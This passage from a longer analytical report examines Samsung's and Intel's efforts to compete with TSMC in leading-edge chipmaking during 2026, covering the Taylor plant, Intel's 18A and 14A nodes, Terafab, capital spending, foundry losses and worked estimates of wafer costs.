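This work brings in money and keeps customers in contact with Samsung's engineers, but it gives Samsung little practice with the transistors it needs to compete with TSMC's N2. EconoTimes reported that AI and high-performance computing rose from under 20% of Samsung's foundry revenue in 2025 to more than 30% in 2026. Much of that increase may have come from FinFET chips.

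The next generation of memory, HBM5, could help more. Samsung plans to give it a 2-nanometer base die, according to EconoTimes. If HBM5 sells well, Samsung's memory business would give the 2-nanometer lines steady work regardless of how many outside customers Samsung attracts.

### The Taylor plant

Samsung's case for large outside orders depends heavily on its plant in Taylor, Texas. The company began building there in 2022 and intended to open the plant in the second half of 2024, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). The project stalled in 2024 and 2025 until Tesla's contract gave the plant a customer. Nine months after the contract, Samsung held a ceremony for the arrival of equipment.

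| Date | Taylor plant |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Construction begins |
| Second half of 2024 | Original opening date |
| 2024 and 2025 | Construction stalls |
| July 2025 | Tesla signs its contract |
| April 2026 | Equipment begins to arrive |
| September 2026 | Samsung reportedly makes AI5 prototype wafers |
| December 2026 | Reported start of trial operations |
| 2027 | Planned volume production |
| 2030 | Planned volume production at a second fab |

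Reports on the timing of Samsung's trial production of AI5 are hard to reconcile. 金融界 said in September that Samsung had brought it forward because its advanced lines in Korea were full. In November, Free Press Journal relayed a Korea Herald report that trial operations would begin in mid-to-late December. Samsung may have run a few early wafers on part of the line and planned a fuller trial for December, or the September report may have been premature. EconoTimes gives early 2027 for the start of full production, but Musk's date for AI5 is the middle of that year.

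Tom's Hardware puts the plant's target capacity at around 50,000 wafers a month, using SF2P+, a third-generation version of Samsung's 2-nanometer process. At the reported price of $20,000 a wafer, running at that capacity would bring in $12 billion a year and nearly double the foundry's revenue. At the same price, the Tesla contract would pay for about 825,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month from late 2027 through 2033, which is less than a quarter of the plant's target capacity.

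Yet EconoTimes reported that Samsung had already assigned all of the first fab's planned capacity. Other customers may have taken most of it, or Tesla may want far more chips than the contract covers. Or Samsung may be counting only an early phase with far fewer machines. These explanations imply very different things about how broad Samsung's customer base is.

Samsung is preparing to expand anyway. *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor* (Nam, 2026) reported in July that Samsung would begin building the fab by the end of the year. 金融界 mentioned speculation that it would use Samsung's 1.4-nanometer process. The decision shows Samsung's confidence, but the company must still prove that its first fab can deliver.

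### Overflow customers or lasting ones

Samsung may be getting these orders only because TSMC is full. Waits for TSMC's 3-nanometer chips had passed a year by June, according to the headline of Tsai (2026), *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel*. 권 reported in August that prices for advanced wafers had risen by around 30% in two years. TechSpot wrote that AMD was interested in Samsung because Apple and Nvidia had booked TSMC's most advanced capacity.

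If this reading is right, Samsung may never receive many of the orders. TSMC expects to more than double the capacity of its N2 family in 2027, while the reported Google, Amazon and AMD processors would not reach volume production until 2028. Customers still in talks with Samsung would lose almost nothing by returning to TSMC. Google and Qualcomm already moved orders away from Samsung at 3 nanometers.

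More hopefully, overflow work could give Samsung the volume it needs to improve. How much it needs depends on how quickly defects fall with experience. Suppose Samsung aims to cut its defect density from 0.5 per cm², which matches the reported 60% yield on small chips, to 0.2. If every doubling of the total number of wafers processed cuts the density by 30%, that total would have to reach about six times its current level. If each doubling cuts the density by only 15%, the total would have to reach about 50 times its current level. Taylor at full capacity could plausibly supply the smaller increase within a few years, but probably not the larger one.

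Tesla's order fits the hopeful reading better than most. Tesla would have had little reason to sign a contract through 2033 if it only wanted to escape a temporary shortage, and TechSpot reported that Samsung would be the only maker of AI6. But Tesla may also value a plant in Texas or more bargaining power with TSMC, so it didn't necessarily choose Samsung for its process.

Both readings can be true for a while, since customers may come because TSMC is full and stay because Samsung has improved. Samsung expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 for all processes at 8 nanometers and below, which fits either reading. Clearer evidence should come once TSMC has spare capacity. If outside customers then place repeat 2-nanometer orders without a large discount, that would suggest Samsung has improved. So would a decision by Google to go from ordering an input/output die from Samsung to ordering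 the computing core of a TPU. Cancellations soon after TSMC's waiting times fell would suggest that customers had come because TSMC was full, especially if Samsung's yields had stopped improving.

AI5 may provide the earliest good test, because Tesla will be able to compare the two foundries' versions of the same chip. If Tesla can get all the AI5 chips it wants from TSMC and still buys a large share from Samsung, it probably regards Samsung as more than a temporary substitute.

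## Intel's orders

Intel has much less outside foundry business than Samsung, but its own processors give it a strong reason to keep making leading-edge chips. In November 2026 it announced an outside customer for its 18A process, without naming the company or giving the size of the order. In July 2026 Intel committed to making its next node, 14A, in volume, although no company has announced an order for it. Eight large chip buyers are reportedly evaluating 14A. As long as Intel keeps to that plan, TSMC will not become the sole producer, but it could still become the only practical supplier of AI accelerators.

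### The 14A warning and its reversal

In July 2025 Intel warned in a regulatory filing that it might pause or drop 14A unless it found significant outside customers, according to Futunn's *intel 10 q q2 2025 earnings report*. The warning also covered the nodes after 14A, so Intel was saying it might quit the leading edge, which would have left only TSMC and Samsung.

Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan blamed the cost of equipment. Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* quotes the reasoning that Intel's own products could provide a reasonable return on every node up to 18A, but 14A also needed a meaningful outside customer. In a memo to employees, *lip bu tan steps in the right direction*, Tan wrote that "there are no more blank checks" and promised to invest in 14A only with confirmed customer commitments.

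Intel's problem is filling the fab. If its products used only 60% of a 14A fab's capacity, the fixed cost per wafer would be 67% higher than in a full fab. An outside customer could fill the remaining 40%, but so could higher demand for Intel's own processors.

Demand for those processors did rise. In April 2026, Tan reported that demand exceeded supply in all of Intel's businesses and that Intel had moved more of its own future products to 14A (Intel, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, first quarter 2026). Benzinga's *Intel Just Took 14A Off Death Row* (2026) notes that Intel was still warning then that it might delay or abandon the node. Three months later, Intel committed to volume production in 2028. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reported that sales had grown 25% in a year.

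In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the second quarter, Tan attributed the decision to encouraging progress with outside customers and increased demand for Intel's own products. 14A also had better defect density and transistor performance than 18A had at the same stage. Intel had more money to spend than a year earlier, and the US government had become a shareholder.

Intel still had no announced 14A customer, the condition it had set in 2025. It may have had private assurances, but the simpler explanation is that its own products now justified the investment. Some coverage still repeated the warning after the decision. TechSpot's September article *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) dates the warning only to "July", which must mean July 2025.

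A commitment based on Intel's own sales is less secure than one based on contracts, because those sales could fall. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reported that data center revenue rose 78% in a year while PC revenue fell 5%, and that Intel expected the PC slowdown to last until at least mid-2027. Intel's growth therefore depends on AI spending, as does most of the outside interest in 14A. If that spending collapsed, Intel could lose demand for its own products and outside demand for 14A at the same time.

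### The first outside 18A customer

Tan told a conference in Austin on November 18, 2026 that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer would use 18A-P, the improved version of the process. Rojas adds that Intel did not disclose the order's volume or expected revenue. Some analysts guessed that the buyer was a major chip designer or a cloud company.

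On the scale used for Samsung's customers, this counts as a signed contract, and a named executive announced it. It is still weaker evidence than Tesla's contract with Samsung, for which the buyer, the product and the $16.5 billion value are known. Tan could have been describing a small order for a minor chip or an order for a whole line of processors. Press reports have linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac chips, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal.

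It is odd to call this customer the first, and Stan notes that Intel did not explain how it differed from the others. Microsoft announced in early 2024 that it would have a chip made on 18A, and Amazon's cloud business announced similar plans later that year. Tan's July 2025 memo described the US government as an important 18A customer, and Intel also mentioned "other initial committed customers" on that month's earnings call (AllMind, *INTC Q2 2025 Earnings Call*). In August 2026 the Japanese chip designer Socionext announced that it would develop chips on 18A-P.

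Tan was probably counting only contracts for high-volume commercial production. The earlier announcements may have covered prototypes, small government orders or plans that never became firm orders. Some of the earlier customers may instead have withdrawn. Either way, the 2024 announcements meant less than they seemed to at the time, which is a reason to be cautious about the latest one.

Intel's revenue from outside customers is growing from a very low level. It was $174 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $293 million in the second, or 3% and 5% of the foundry's total revenue. For the third quarter, Blackwood gives foundry revenue of $6.7 billion, including $6.3 billion of sales between Intel's own divisions, which leaves roughly $400 million, or 6%, from outside customers. Samsung's foundry revenue was about 11 times Intel's outside revenue in the second quarter. Intel's figures also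 include packaging, so its outside sales of leading-edge wafers must be smaller.

The new customer may not add much to these figures for some time. A customer starting a design now probably wouldn't reach volume production before 2028. One that had already designed a chip for 18A could get there sooner, because Intel says those designs are compatible with 18A-P.

### Microsoft's packaging agreement

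On the day of Tan's announcement, Intel (2026) also published a long-term agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft will use Intel's advanced packaging for chips it designs for its Azure cloud, and Intel will supply it with Xeon server processors for several years. Neither part moves production of a Microsoft-designed chip from TSMC to Intel.

Packaging begins after a fab has finished the wafers and cut them into chips. Intel's technology, EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), links neighboring chiplets through small pieces of silicon embedded in the base of the package. TSMC's CoWoS-S uses one large sheet of silicon beneath all the chips. With either method, the chips can come from another company's fab, so TSMC could make Microsoft's processors and send them to Intel for assembly.

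That is a likely arrangement for Microsoft's AI accelerators. According to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026), TSMC manufactured and packaged the Maia 100 and Maia 200. The Maia 300, which Microsoft announced in October 2026, has computing chiplets made on TSMC's N2P process. Microsoft and Intel have not disclosed which chip will use EMIB, when production will start or how much Microsoft will pay.

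The agreement could help AI companies get more accelerators without reducing their dependence on TSMC's wafers. Suppose TSMC can make enough wafers for 100 accelerators a day but can package only 80. If Intel packages the other 20, output rises by a quarter, and every accelerator still contains TSMC silicon. Intel's packaging would not raise output if TSMC's wafer supply were the tighter limit.

Intel's packaging also has to work at the sizes that accelerators need. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the size of a full lithography exposure, or about 43 cm². He said that probably no other company could do so (张 published a transcript). Tan claims that EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's technology, can do things that today's mainstream packaging cannot. Customers' products that use EMIB-T are due to reach high volume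 in 2027, which should settle at least part of the dispute.

The Xeon supply is different, because Intel can make those chips in its own fabs. If Microsoft buys Xeons instead of AMD's server processors, which TSMC makes, TSMC will lose a little business. But Xeons are finished Intel products, so buying them doesn't help a company that needs a manufacturer for its own design.

### The companies evaluating 14A

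Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tesla were all evaluating 14A in September 2026, according to a note from the investment bank Piper Sandler that TechSpot reported. They include most of the largest buyers of leading-edge chips. None had announced a commitment.

The table uses the same scale as for Samsung's customers.

| Customer | Product or process | Latest evidence | Rank |
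|---|---|---|---|
| Intel itself | 18A processors | 2026 | Volume shipment |
| Unnamed customer | 18A-P | November 2026 | Signed contract |
| Microsoft | EMIB packaging, not wafers | November 2026 | Signed contract |
| Socionext | 18A-P | August 2026 | Public plan to develop chips, below a tape-out |
| Tesla, with SpaceX | 14A, for the Terafab plant | August 2026 | Evaluation, with a public partnership |
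| Amazon, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm | 14A | September 2026 | Evaluation |
| Apple | 14A; possibly 18A-P | September 2026 | Evaluation for 14A; unconfirmed reports for 18A-P |

None of the eight companies has publicly signed for 14A since September. Intel named no new high-volume customer in its October results, and Hsiao described its work on outside customers' programs as unfinished. On December 4, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported that some customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure future capacity. A prepayment would be stronger evidence than a signed contract, but a customer that is only considering one has not risked money. Buying shares would be weaker evidence than prepaying for wafers, because an investor can profit from Intel's processor business without using its foundry.

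The absence of contracts is not yet a bad sign. Chip designers need a nearly complete process design kit before they can do most of the detailed work on a product, and Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A kit only in October. In April Tan predicted that the first design commitments would come between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027, so Intel will have missed its own forecast if no large customer has signed by mid-2027. Piper Sandler thought Intel needed a major customer by early 2027 to be ready for production in 2028.

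Google, Amazon, AMD and Qualcomm are also talking to Samsung, and each may choose Intel, Samsung or neither. Counting them as prospects for both would exaggerate how much business is likely to leave TSMC. Evaluating 14A is also cheap for companies of this size, and it gives them leverage in price talks with TSMC even if they never intend to leave.

TSMC's shortage makes the interest more believable. Piper Sandler said that TSMC's capacity was sold out through 2028 and that customers wanted more manufacturing and packaging outside Taiwan. But outside orders might not reach volume until after 2028. Wei estimates that it takes three to five years to get from the start of design to high volume, so a customer that signed in early 2027 would reach high volume between 2030 and 2032. Even if Wei exaggerates the delay, Intel could meet its 2028 target entirely with its own chips and have few outside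 customers in production until around 2030.

The capacity involved could be large enough to matter for AI. Piper Sandler estimated that equipping a 14A fab for 20,000 wafers a month would cost about $10 billion. If Intel used half of those wafers for outside customers, it could make them about 7.7 million 8 cm² chips a year before yield losses. But Intel could just as easily use most of the capacity for its own processors.

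### Terafab

The largest potential use of 14A outside Intel's own fabs is Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reported that the two companies presented the first phase in August 2026. That phase is expected to cost $16.8 billion and use 14A. The finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and would make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site.

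SpaceX and Tesla want Terafab to make processors only for Musk's companies. Some would go in Tesla's robots and self-driving taxis, and more powerful ones would go in data centers that SpaceX hopes to put in space. The two companies expect to need more than one terawatt of computing hardware a year but have given no date for reaching that level. One terawatt would be a billion accelerators at 1,000 watts each. With 64 large chips per wafer and no losses, Terafab would need to process about 1.3 million wafers a month.

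At Piper Sandler's estimate of equipment costs, the first phase's $16.8 billion would buy enough equipment to make at most 34,000 wafers a month, less than 3% of the number required. The real figure would be lower, since the money must presumably also cover the buildings. Even so, 34,000 wafers a month would be a large order for 14A, and Musk's companies can probably afford it. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) reports that SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

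Terafab's start depends on Intel's schedule for 14A, so the plant is unlikely to reach volume production before 2028. A plant run by people new to chipmaking would probably take longer.

When Intel joined the project in April 2026, it described its role as supporting Terafab, and Tan spoke of looking for unconventional ways to make chip manufacturing more efficient. These statements leave open whether Intel would license 14A to Musk's companies, help run the plant or sell them wafers from its own fabs. A license would bring Intel income and extend the use of its process, but Intel's engineers would have to teach the process to companies that have never run a leading-edge fab.

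TSMC then became a possible participant in Terafab. DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC* reported the talks in October, after reports that TSMC was considering a manufacturing hub in Texas. Musk wrote that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it. On October 15 Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. He left ownership open but insisted that any such plant "must be run by TSMC".

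The two positions conflict if both are about the whole plant, but they could be compatible if TSMC subleased a separate building and ran it with its own staff while Musk's companies ran the rest. Wei has good reasons to demand control, because customers expect the same yields at every TSMC site and trust the company with their designs. Musk wants a supply that doesn't depend on another company's priorities, and told investors that SpaceX expected to receive only a very small percentage of Nvidia's processors in 2027.

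| Outcome | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|
| Musk's companies run Terafab on 14A | A fourth company makes leading-edge logic, but only for Musk's companies |
| They run most of it and TSMC subleases part | The same, except that TSMC also gains capacity |
| TSMC runs the whole plant | TSMC gains share, and Intel may lose a major prospective 14A customer |
| The project stalls | Musk's companies keep relying on other chipmakers |

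In the first case, the new producer would depend on Intel, because serious trouble with 14A would affect them both. Other AI companies could not buy Terafab's chips, although they might benefit if Musk's companies ordered less from TSMC. The third case would make production less concentrated in Taiwan, by moving some of it to the United States, but more concentrated in one company.

Terafab could also hurt Samsung, because it plans to make the kinds of chip that Tesla now orders from Samsung and TSMC. Tesla's existing contract gives Samsung some protection, but a successful Terafab might take the orders that Samsung would otherwise receive after AI6. Intel would then have gained a customer partly by taking business from Samsung, TSMC's other rival.

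### Competing with its own customers

Intel makes millions of its own processors, which guarantees its fabs some volume. It can therefore avoid the cycle of few orders and slow learning that hurt Samsung at 3 nanometers, and its engineers can find defects before they affect an outside customer's chip. Tan argues that successfully making Intel's own products on 18A gives outside customers "important validation". The 70% yield that Tan reported in November came from a process with hardly any outside orders.

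Intel's processor business also makes some customers wary of using its foundry. A foundry receives the complete physical design of a chip long before the chip goes on sale and learns how many the customer plans to sell. TSMC sells no chips of its own, whereas Intel competes with AMD in both PC and server processors. Nvidia and Qualcomm also sell processors that compete with Intel's, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft design server chips that can replace Xeons in their data centers. Of the eight companies evaluating 14A, Tesla probably has the least reason to worry about Intel as a competitor.

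Intel is adding to the overlap by preparing a data center graphics processor, the GPU D-Series, and it has started a business that designs custom chips for other companies. It expects to extend that business "eventually" to accelerators. The custom business could bring work to Intel's fabs from companies without large design teams, but it could also discourage companies that already design accelerators from relying on Intel to make them.

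Confidentiality may be the easier problem to solve. Intel can keep customers' designs away from its product teams and agree to heavy penalties for leaks. Customers have accepted a similar conflict of interest at Samsung, which has made phone processors for Qualcomm while selling its own.

Intel has a harder time promising customers a fair share of its wafers during a shortage. Suppose it can make 100 wafers and has orders for 90 from its own product divisions and 30 from a customer. It is 20 wafers short, and it may earn more from a wafer by turning it into its own server processors than by selling it to the customer. In October Tan said Intel's immediate priority was to increase the supply of Xeons, its server processors. A rival such as AMD would then be asking Intel to give up server sales to make AMD's chips.

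Customers who prepay could demand reserved capacity and compensation if Intel failed to deliver it. This may be why some are considering prepayments even though Intel's finance chief said the company does "not need to raise money". An order from AMD for a major server processor would be unusually good evidence that Intel had overcome the conflict, since few companies would risk more by trusting it. An order from Tesla would be welcome business, but much weaker evidence that Intel's direct competitors would use its foundry.

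## What spending and accounts show

TSMC is investing about three times as much as Intel in plants and equipment in 2026, and its current earnings more than cover the cost. Intel's foundry business loses about $2 billion a quarter, and Samsung does not publish separate results for its foundry. TSMC's advantage makes it harder for both rivals to keep up but doesn't force them to quit, because each has another business that can pay for the foundry's losses. The greater danger is building a plant for a new node and not getting enough orders to fill it.

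### Capital spending

Capital spending is the money a company puts into buildings and equipment that it will use for years.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | About $41 billion | $60–64 billion | $75–90 billion, by analysts' estimates |
| Intel | About $18 billion | More than $20 billion | "Significantly above" 2026 |
| Samsung's foundry | Not published | Not published | Not published |

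TSMC's figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the company. In October 2026 it said it was too early to give one for 2027. For that year, 张 listed forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average estimate of $75 billion from a Bloomberg survey. Intel's 2025 figure is a forecast from October of that year, reported in Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Its later figures come from *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026), Intel's prepared remarks for its July earnings call. None of these totals is limited to 2-nanometer fabs. TSMC, for example, is also adding 3-nanometer plants and packaging lines.

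TSMC and Intel each invest about a third of their revenue. TSMC's 2026 budget is about 35% of the revenue it expects for the year, and Intel's is at least 32%. TSMC outspends Intel because it sells more. The gap is growing because TSMC expects its revenue to rise by about 44% in 2026, while Intel's is on course to rise by about 17% from $52.9 billion in 2025. TSMC spent 2.3 times as much as Intel in 2025 and will spend about three times as much in 2026. The 2026 difference, roughly $40 billion, is more than the reported cost of Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas.

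Samsung's foundry spending is much harder to estimate, because the company reports capital spending for its whole chip division, including memory. Tom's Hardware puts the part of the Taylor project tied to US funding at over $37 billion. Spread evenly from 2022 through 2030, that would be about $4 billion a year. But the project was delayed, and equipment began to arrive only in April 2026. If equipment makes up two thirds of the cost and all of it arrives in 2026 and 2027, Samsung would be spending about $12 billion a year on equipment there. Neither estimate includes 2-nanometer equipment in South Korea. Samsung's foundry probably spends less than Intel, but the evidence is limited.

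### The ability to pay

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. TSMC's was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Intel's was 43%, and the company expects it to fall to 37.1% in the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

New nodes also lower TSMC's margin, which fell by 1.3 percentage points from the second quarter to the third, mainly because early production on N2 is expensive. TSMC also expects its overseas plants to take 3 to 4 points off its margin in the next few years, up from nearly 2 in 2026. It can absorb these costs much more easily than a company whose margin is below 40%.

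The difference in cash is larger still. TSMC's operations brought in about $29 billion in the third quarter, and it spent $13.8 billion on plants and equipment. That left $15 billion before dividends, about three quarters of Intel's minimum budget for the whole year. Intel's operations brought in $5.1 billion in the same quarter, according to Blackwood, roughly a quarter of what it plans to invest in 2026.

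Intel does not expect positive free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in 2026 (박, 2026, *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목*). It has also warned that it probably won't have any in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Intel Just Warned It Probably Won’t Generate Free Cash Flow Next Year*). It has therefore needed other sources of money, and Blackwood notes that it completed a $23 billion sale of new shares. That would pay for about a year of capital spending at the 2026 rate. Intel can still afford to invest, but unlike TSMC, it depends on investors' patience.

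Samsung's foundry depends on profits from memory chips instead. It belongs to the same division as a memory business with record profits. Tom's Hardware argues that this arrangement has given the foundry years that a standalone foundry wouldn't have had. Samsung doesn't publish the foundry's profit or loss separately, so outsiders can't tell how large the subsidy is.

But memory also competes with the foundry for money and factory space. Samsung has already switched planned foundry capacity to DRAM, and it has resumed construction of a fab at Pyeongtaek because of demand for AI memory. While memory is this profitable, Samsung probably earns less from a dollar invested in the foundry than from one invested in memory. That gives it a reason to keep the foundry small, even though memory profits can keep the business going for a long time.

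### Intel's losses and costs

Press figures for Intel's losses differ because they cover different periods and different parts of the company. The table shows the results of Intel's foundry for 2026.

| Intel Foundry, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
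| Loss as a share of revenue | 44% | 36% | 28% |

Intel reported the $2.1 billion loss in July and said it was $348 million smaller than the previous quarter's, which confirms the first figure. Its third-quarter earnings release left out the foundry's operating result, so the $1.9 billion comes from Hsiao. The $11.4 billion in the headline of Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026) is the whole company's net loss over nine months, most of which came from one-time losses in the second quarter.

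Intel's foundry lost $28 billion from the start of 2024 through the second quarter, which was its tenth losing quarter in a row (Lapedus, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*). The third-quarter loss brings the total to about $30 billion. If the loss as a share of revenue kept falling by eight percentage points each quarter, the foundry would break even in the second half of 2027. That may be too hopeful, because Intel will also be preparing its 14A node for production then, which adds costs before it brings in revenue.

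The size of the loss also depends on Intel's internal prices. About $6.3 billion of the foundry's third-quarter revenue came from other parts of Intel. If they had paid 30% more for their wafers, the foundry would have broken even and the product divisions would have earned $1.9 billion less, but Intel's total profit would have been the same. In the second quarter, the PC and data center divisions made a combined operating profit of $4.8 billion, more than twice the foundry's loss. Intel therefore subsidizes its foundry much as Samsung does, but Intel publishes the amount.

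In July, Intel said it had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake chip by roughly 50% since the start of the year and was on track for another 20% by December. Higher yields explain much of the 50% cut. At the 7% monthly improvement Intel has described, the number of good chips per wafer would rise by half in six months, which would cut the cost of each chip by a third. To reach 50%, Intel must also have made each wafer about 25% cheaper. Intel mentioned faster production and fuller factories, which could account for that.

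Hsiao's headline in October reported a smaller cut in the cost of 18A, 40%. That figure may describe wafers or a mix of products rather than one chip, or be measured from a different date, so it doesn't necessarily mean that costs had risen since July. Hsiao also wrote that the savings were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds, which would explain how one chip's cost could halve while the foundry still lost $1.9 billion.

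### Why Intel's shares fell

Intel's shares fell by nearly 30% on October 30, 2026, the day after it published these results. TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) noted that Intel had beaten analysts' estimates of its quarterly earnings. Foundry revenue also exceeded the $6.1 billion analysts expected, according to ServerNews' *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %, несмотря на отличные продажи* (2026).

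Investors were reacting mainly to Intel's forecast. MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) reported that Intel expected fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below analysts' forecast of $17.1 billion. Intel blamed the PC market, where expensive memory has raised computer prices. Gartner and Counterpoint estimated that PC shipments fell by 21% to 22% in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026).

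An explosion had stopped production at Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel, for about two weeks. It lowered Intel's forecast by about $300 million, less than a fifth of the gap between that forecast and the analysts'. The plant mainly makes data center chips on a 10-nanometer process, so the accident was not evidence of trouble with 18A.

The fall is therefore weak evidence about Intel's technology, but it affects Intel's ability to pay for the next node. After a 30% fall, Intel must issue 43% more new shares to raise the same amount. The damage was limited because the shares had more than doubled earlier in the year and were still at least 40% above their price at the start of the year.

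Some analysts had longer-term concerns about Intel. Morgan Stanley expected AMD, Nvidia and the server processors of Amazon and Google to grow faster than the market in 2027. TSMC makes those companies' current server processors, so when Intel loses a sale to them, production moves from Intel's fabs to TSMC's. Asa Hiken of the research firm eMarketer told MarketWatch that investors would keep questioning Intel's foundry business until customers made meaningful commitments.

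### The cost of an empty plant

A fab costs nearly as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full. Suppose a plant costs $37 billion and can process 50,000 wafers a month, roughly the figures reported for Taylor, and that its owner writes off the cost evenly over five years. When full, the plant makes 3 million wafers in that time:

$37 billion / (50,000 × 60 months) ≈ $12,300 per wafer

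If the plant runs half full, the cost doubles to about $24,700 per wafer. The table adds an assumed $5,000 per wafer for materials, power, labor and everything else.

| Share of capacity in use | Plant cost per wafer | Total cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12,300 | $17,300 |
| 75% | $16,400 | $21,400 |
| 50% | $24,700 | $29,700 |

The plant would have to be about 82% full to break even at Samsung's reported price of $20,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer, but only about 49% full at TSMC's reported $30,000. Between those levels, TSMC could make money from a plant where a rival charging Samsung's price would lose money. By the earlier estimate, Tesla's contract would use about 11,000 wafers a month at Taylor. If Samsung had no other customers there, the cost of the plant alone would be about $56,000 per wafer.

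These results depend on rough assumptions. The $37 billion may cover more than one fab, in which case the calculated cost per wafer is too high. Piper Sandler's estimate for 14A, $10 billion of equipment for 20,000 wafers a month, gives about $8,300 per wafer but excludes buildings. Writing the plant off over eight years instead of five would lower the cost per wafer at full capacity to $7,700. The calculation also leaves out interest, research, subsidies and the months a new plant takes to reach full output.

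Once a company has built the plant, it has good reason to keep it running even at a loss. In this example, each extra wafer costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000, so closing the plant would increase the loss. A struggling chipmaker is therefore more likely to leave the leading edge by not building for the next node than by closing its current plant. Intel's 2025 warning about 14A fits this pattern.

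### Whether the spending gap forces rivals out

The case for an eventual monopoly is that TSMC's advantage compounds. Its profits pay for more capacity, which brings in more customers, and making more wafers helps its engineers raise yields and lower costs. A rival with fewer orders spreads the cost of each node over fewer wafers and has less to invest in the next one. GlobalFoundries, once a competitor at the leading edge, stopped developing its 7-nanometer process in 2018.

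A rival needs only enough money to develop each node and build at least one efficient plant, and enough orders to fill it. At its 2026 rate, Intel would spend $60 billion over three years, well above the reported cost of Samsung's Taylor plant. TSMC's much larger budget mostly pays for more plants, which don't make any single rival plant unworkable. The case for TSMC becoming the sole supplier is stronger if it uses its capacity and high margins to cut prices, because rivals would then need fuller plants to break even. TSMC has little reason to do that during a shortage.

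Samsung and Intel also have protections that GlobalFoundries lacked. Samsung can use memory profits to cover its foundry's losses. Intel's foundry gets about $25 billion a year in revenue from Intel's own products at the third-quarter rate, roughly twice the revenue of Samsung's foundry. Intel's protection would weaken if it lost more of the server market to chips that TSMC makes.

Customer prepayments could help Intel pay for its next plant. A $5 billion prepayment would cover half the equipment needed for 20,000 wafers a month, based on Piper Sandler's estimate, and the customer would share the risk of the plant standing empty. Some of Intel's customers are considering such payments, but none has announced one. If several large buyers paid in advance for 14A, the compounding argument would look much weaker, because TSMC's own customers would be paying to keep a rival in business.

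### If AI investment falls

A slump in AI spending would narrow the dollar gap in investment between TSMC and its rivals, because TSMC has the most to cut. It would probably still hurt the rivals more.

TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter, so even if it could not cut any costs, its revenue would have to fall by more than half before it made an operating loss. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brings in 68% of its revenue. If that business halved, TSMC would still earn about $11.5 billion a quarter before interest and tax. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities, enough for two years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. To reduce the risk of building too much, TSMC has sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centers.

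Intel is much less able to absorb a slump. Its operating margin was 15.3%, and its data center business brought in $7.3 billion of its $16.5 billion revenue. If data center revenue halved and Intel cut no costs, its quarterly operating profit of about $2.5 billion would become a loss of about $1.1 billion. A slump could also help Intel by making memory cheaper and reviving PC sales, but that recovery might come too late to protect the budget for 14A.

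The main danger for Samsung is that memory profits and foundry orders would fall together, since AI demand supports both. Its chip division lost money in a similar downturn, the memory slump of 2023, but the company still brought its 2-nanometer process into production two years later. A second Taylor fab or an expensive 1.4-nanometer node would be harder to justify, especially if TSMC had spare capacity and customers no longer needed an alternative.

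The timing of a slump would matter a great deal for Intel. Intel plans to raise capital spending in 2027 and start volume production of 14A in 2028, but has promised to match its spending closely to customer demand. A slump in early 2027 would come before Intel had bought much of the equipment, when delaying 14A would still save a lot of money. By 2029 Intel would have spent most of that money and would have more reason to keep the plants running.

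## What government backing shows

Government backing has made Intel and Samsung less likely to give up leading-edge chips for lack of money, but there is little evidence that it has won either company a commercial customer. The US government owns part of Intel, has awarded grants to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and is using tariffs to push all three to build in America. TSMC is building the most there, so policies that support Intel also strengthen Intel's main competitor. Japan has gone further by funding a new 2-nanometer manufacturer, Rapidus.

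### The US stake in Intel

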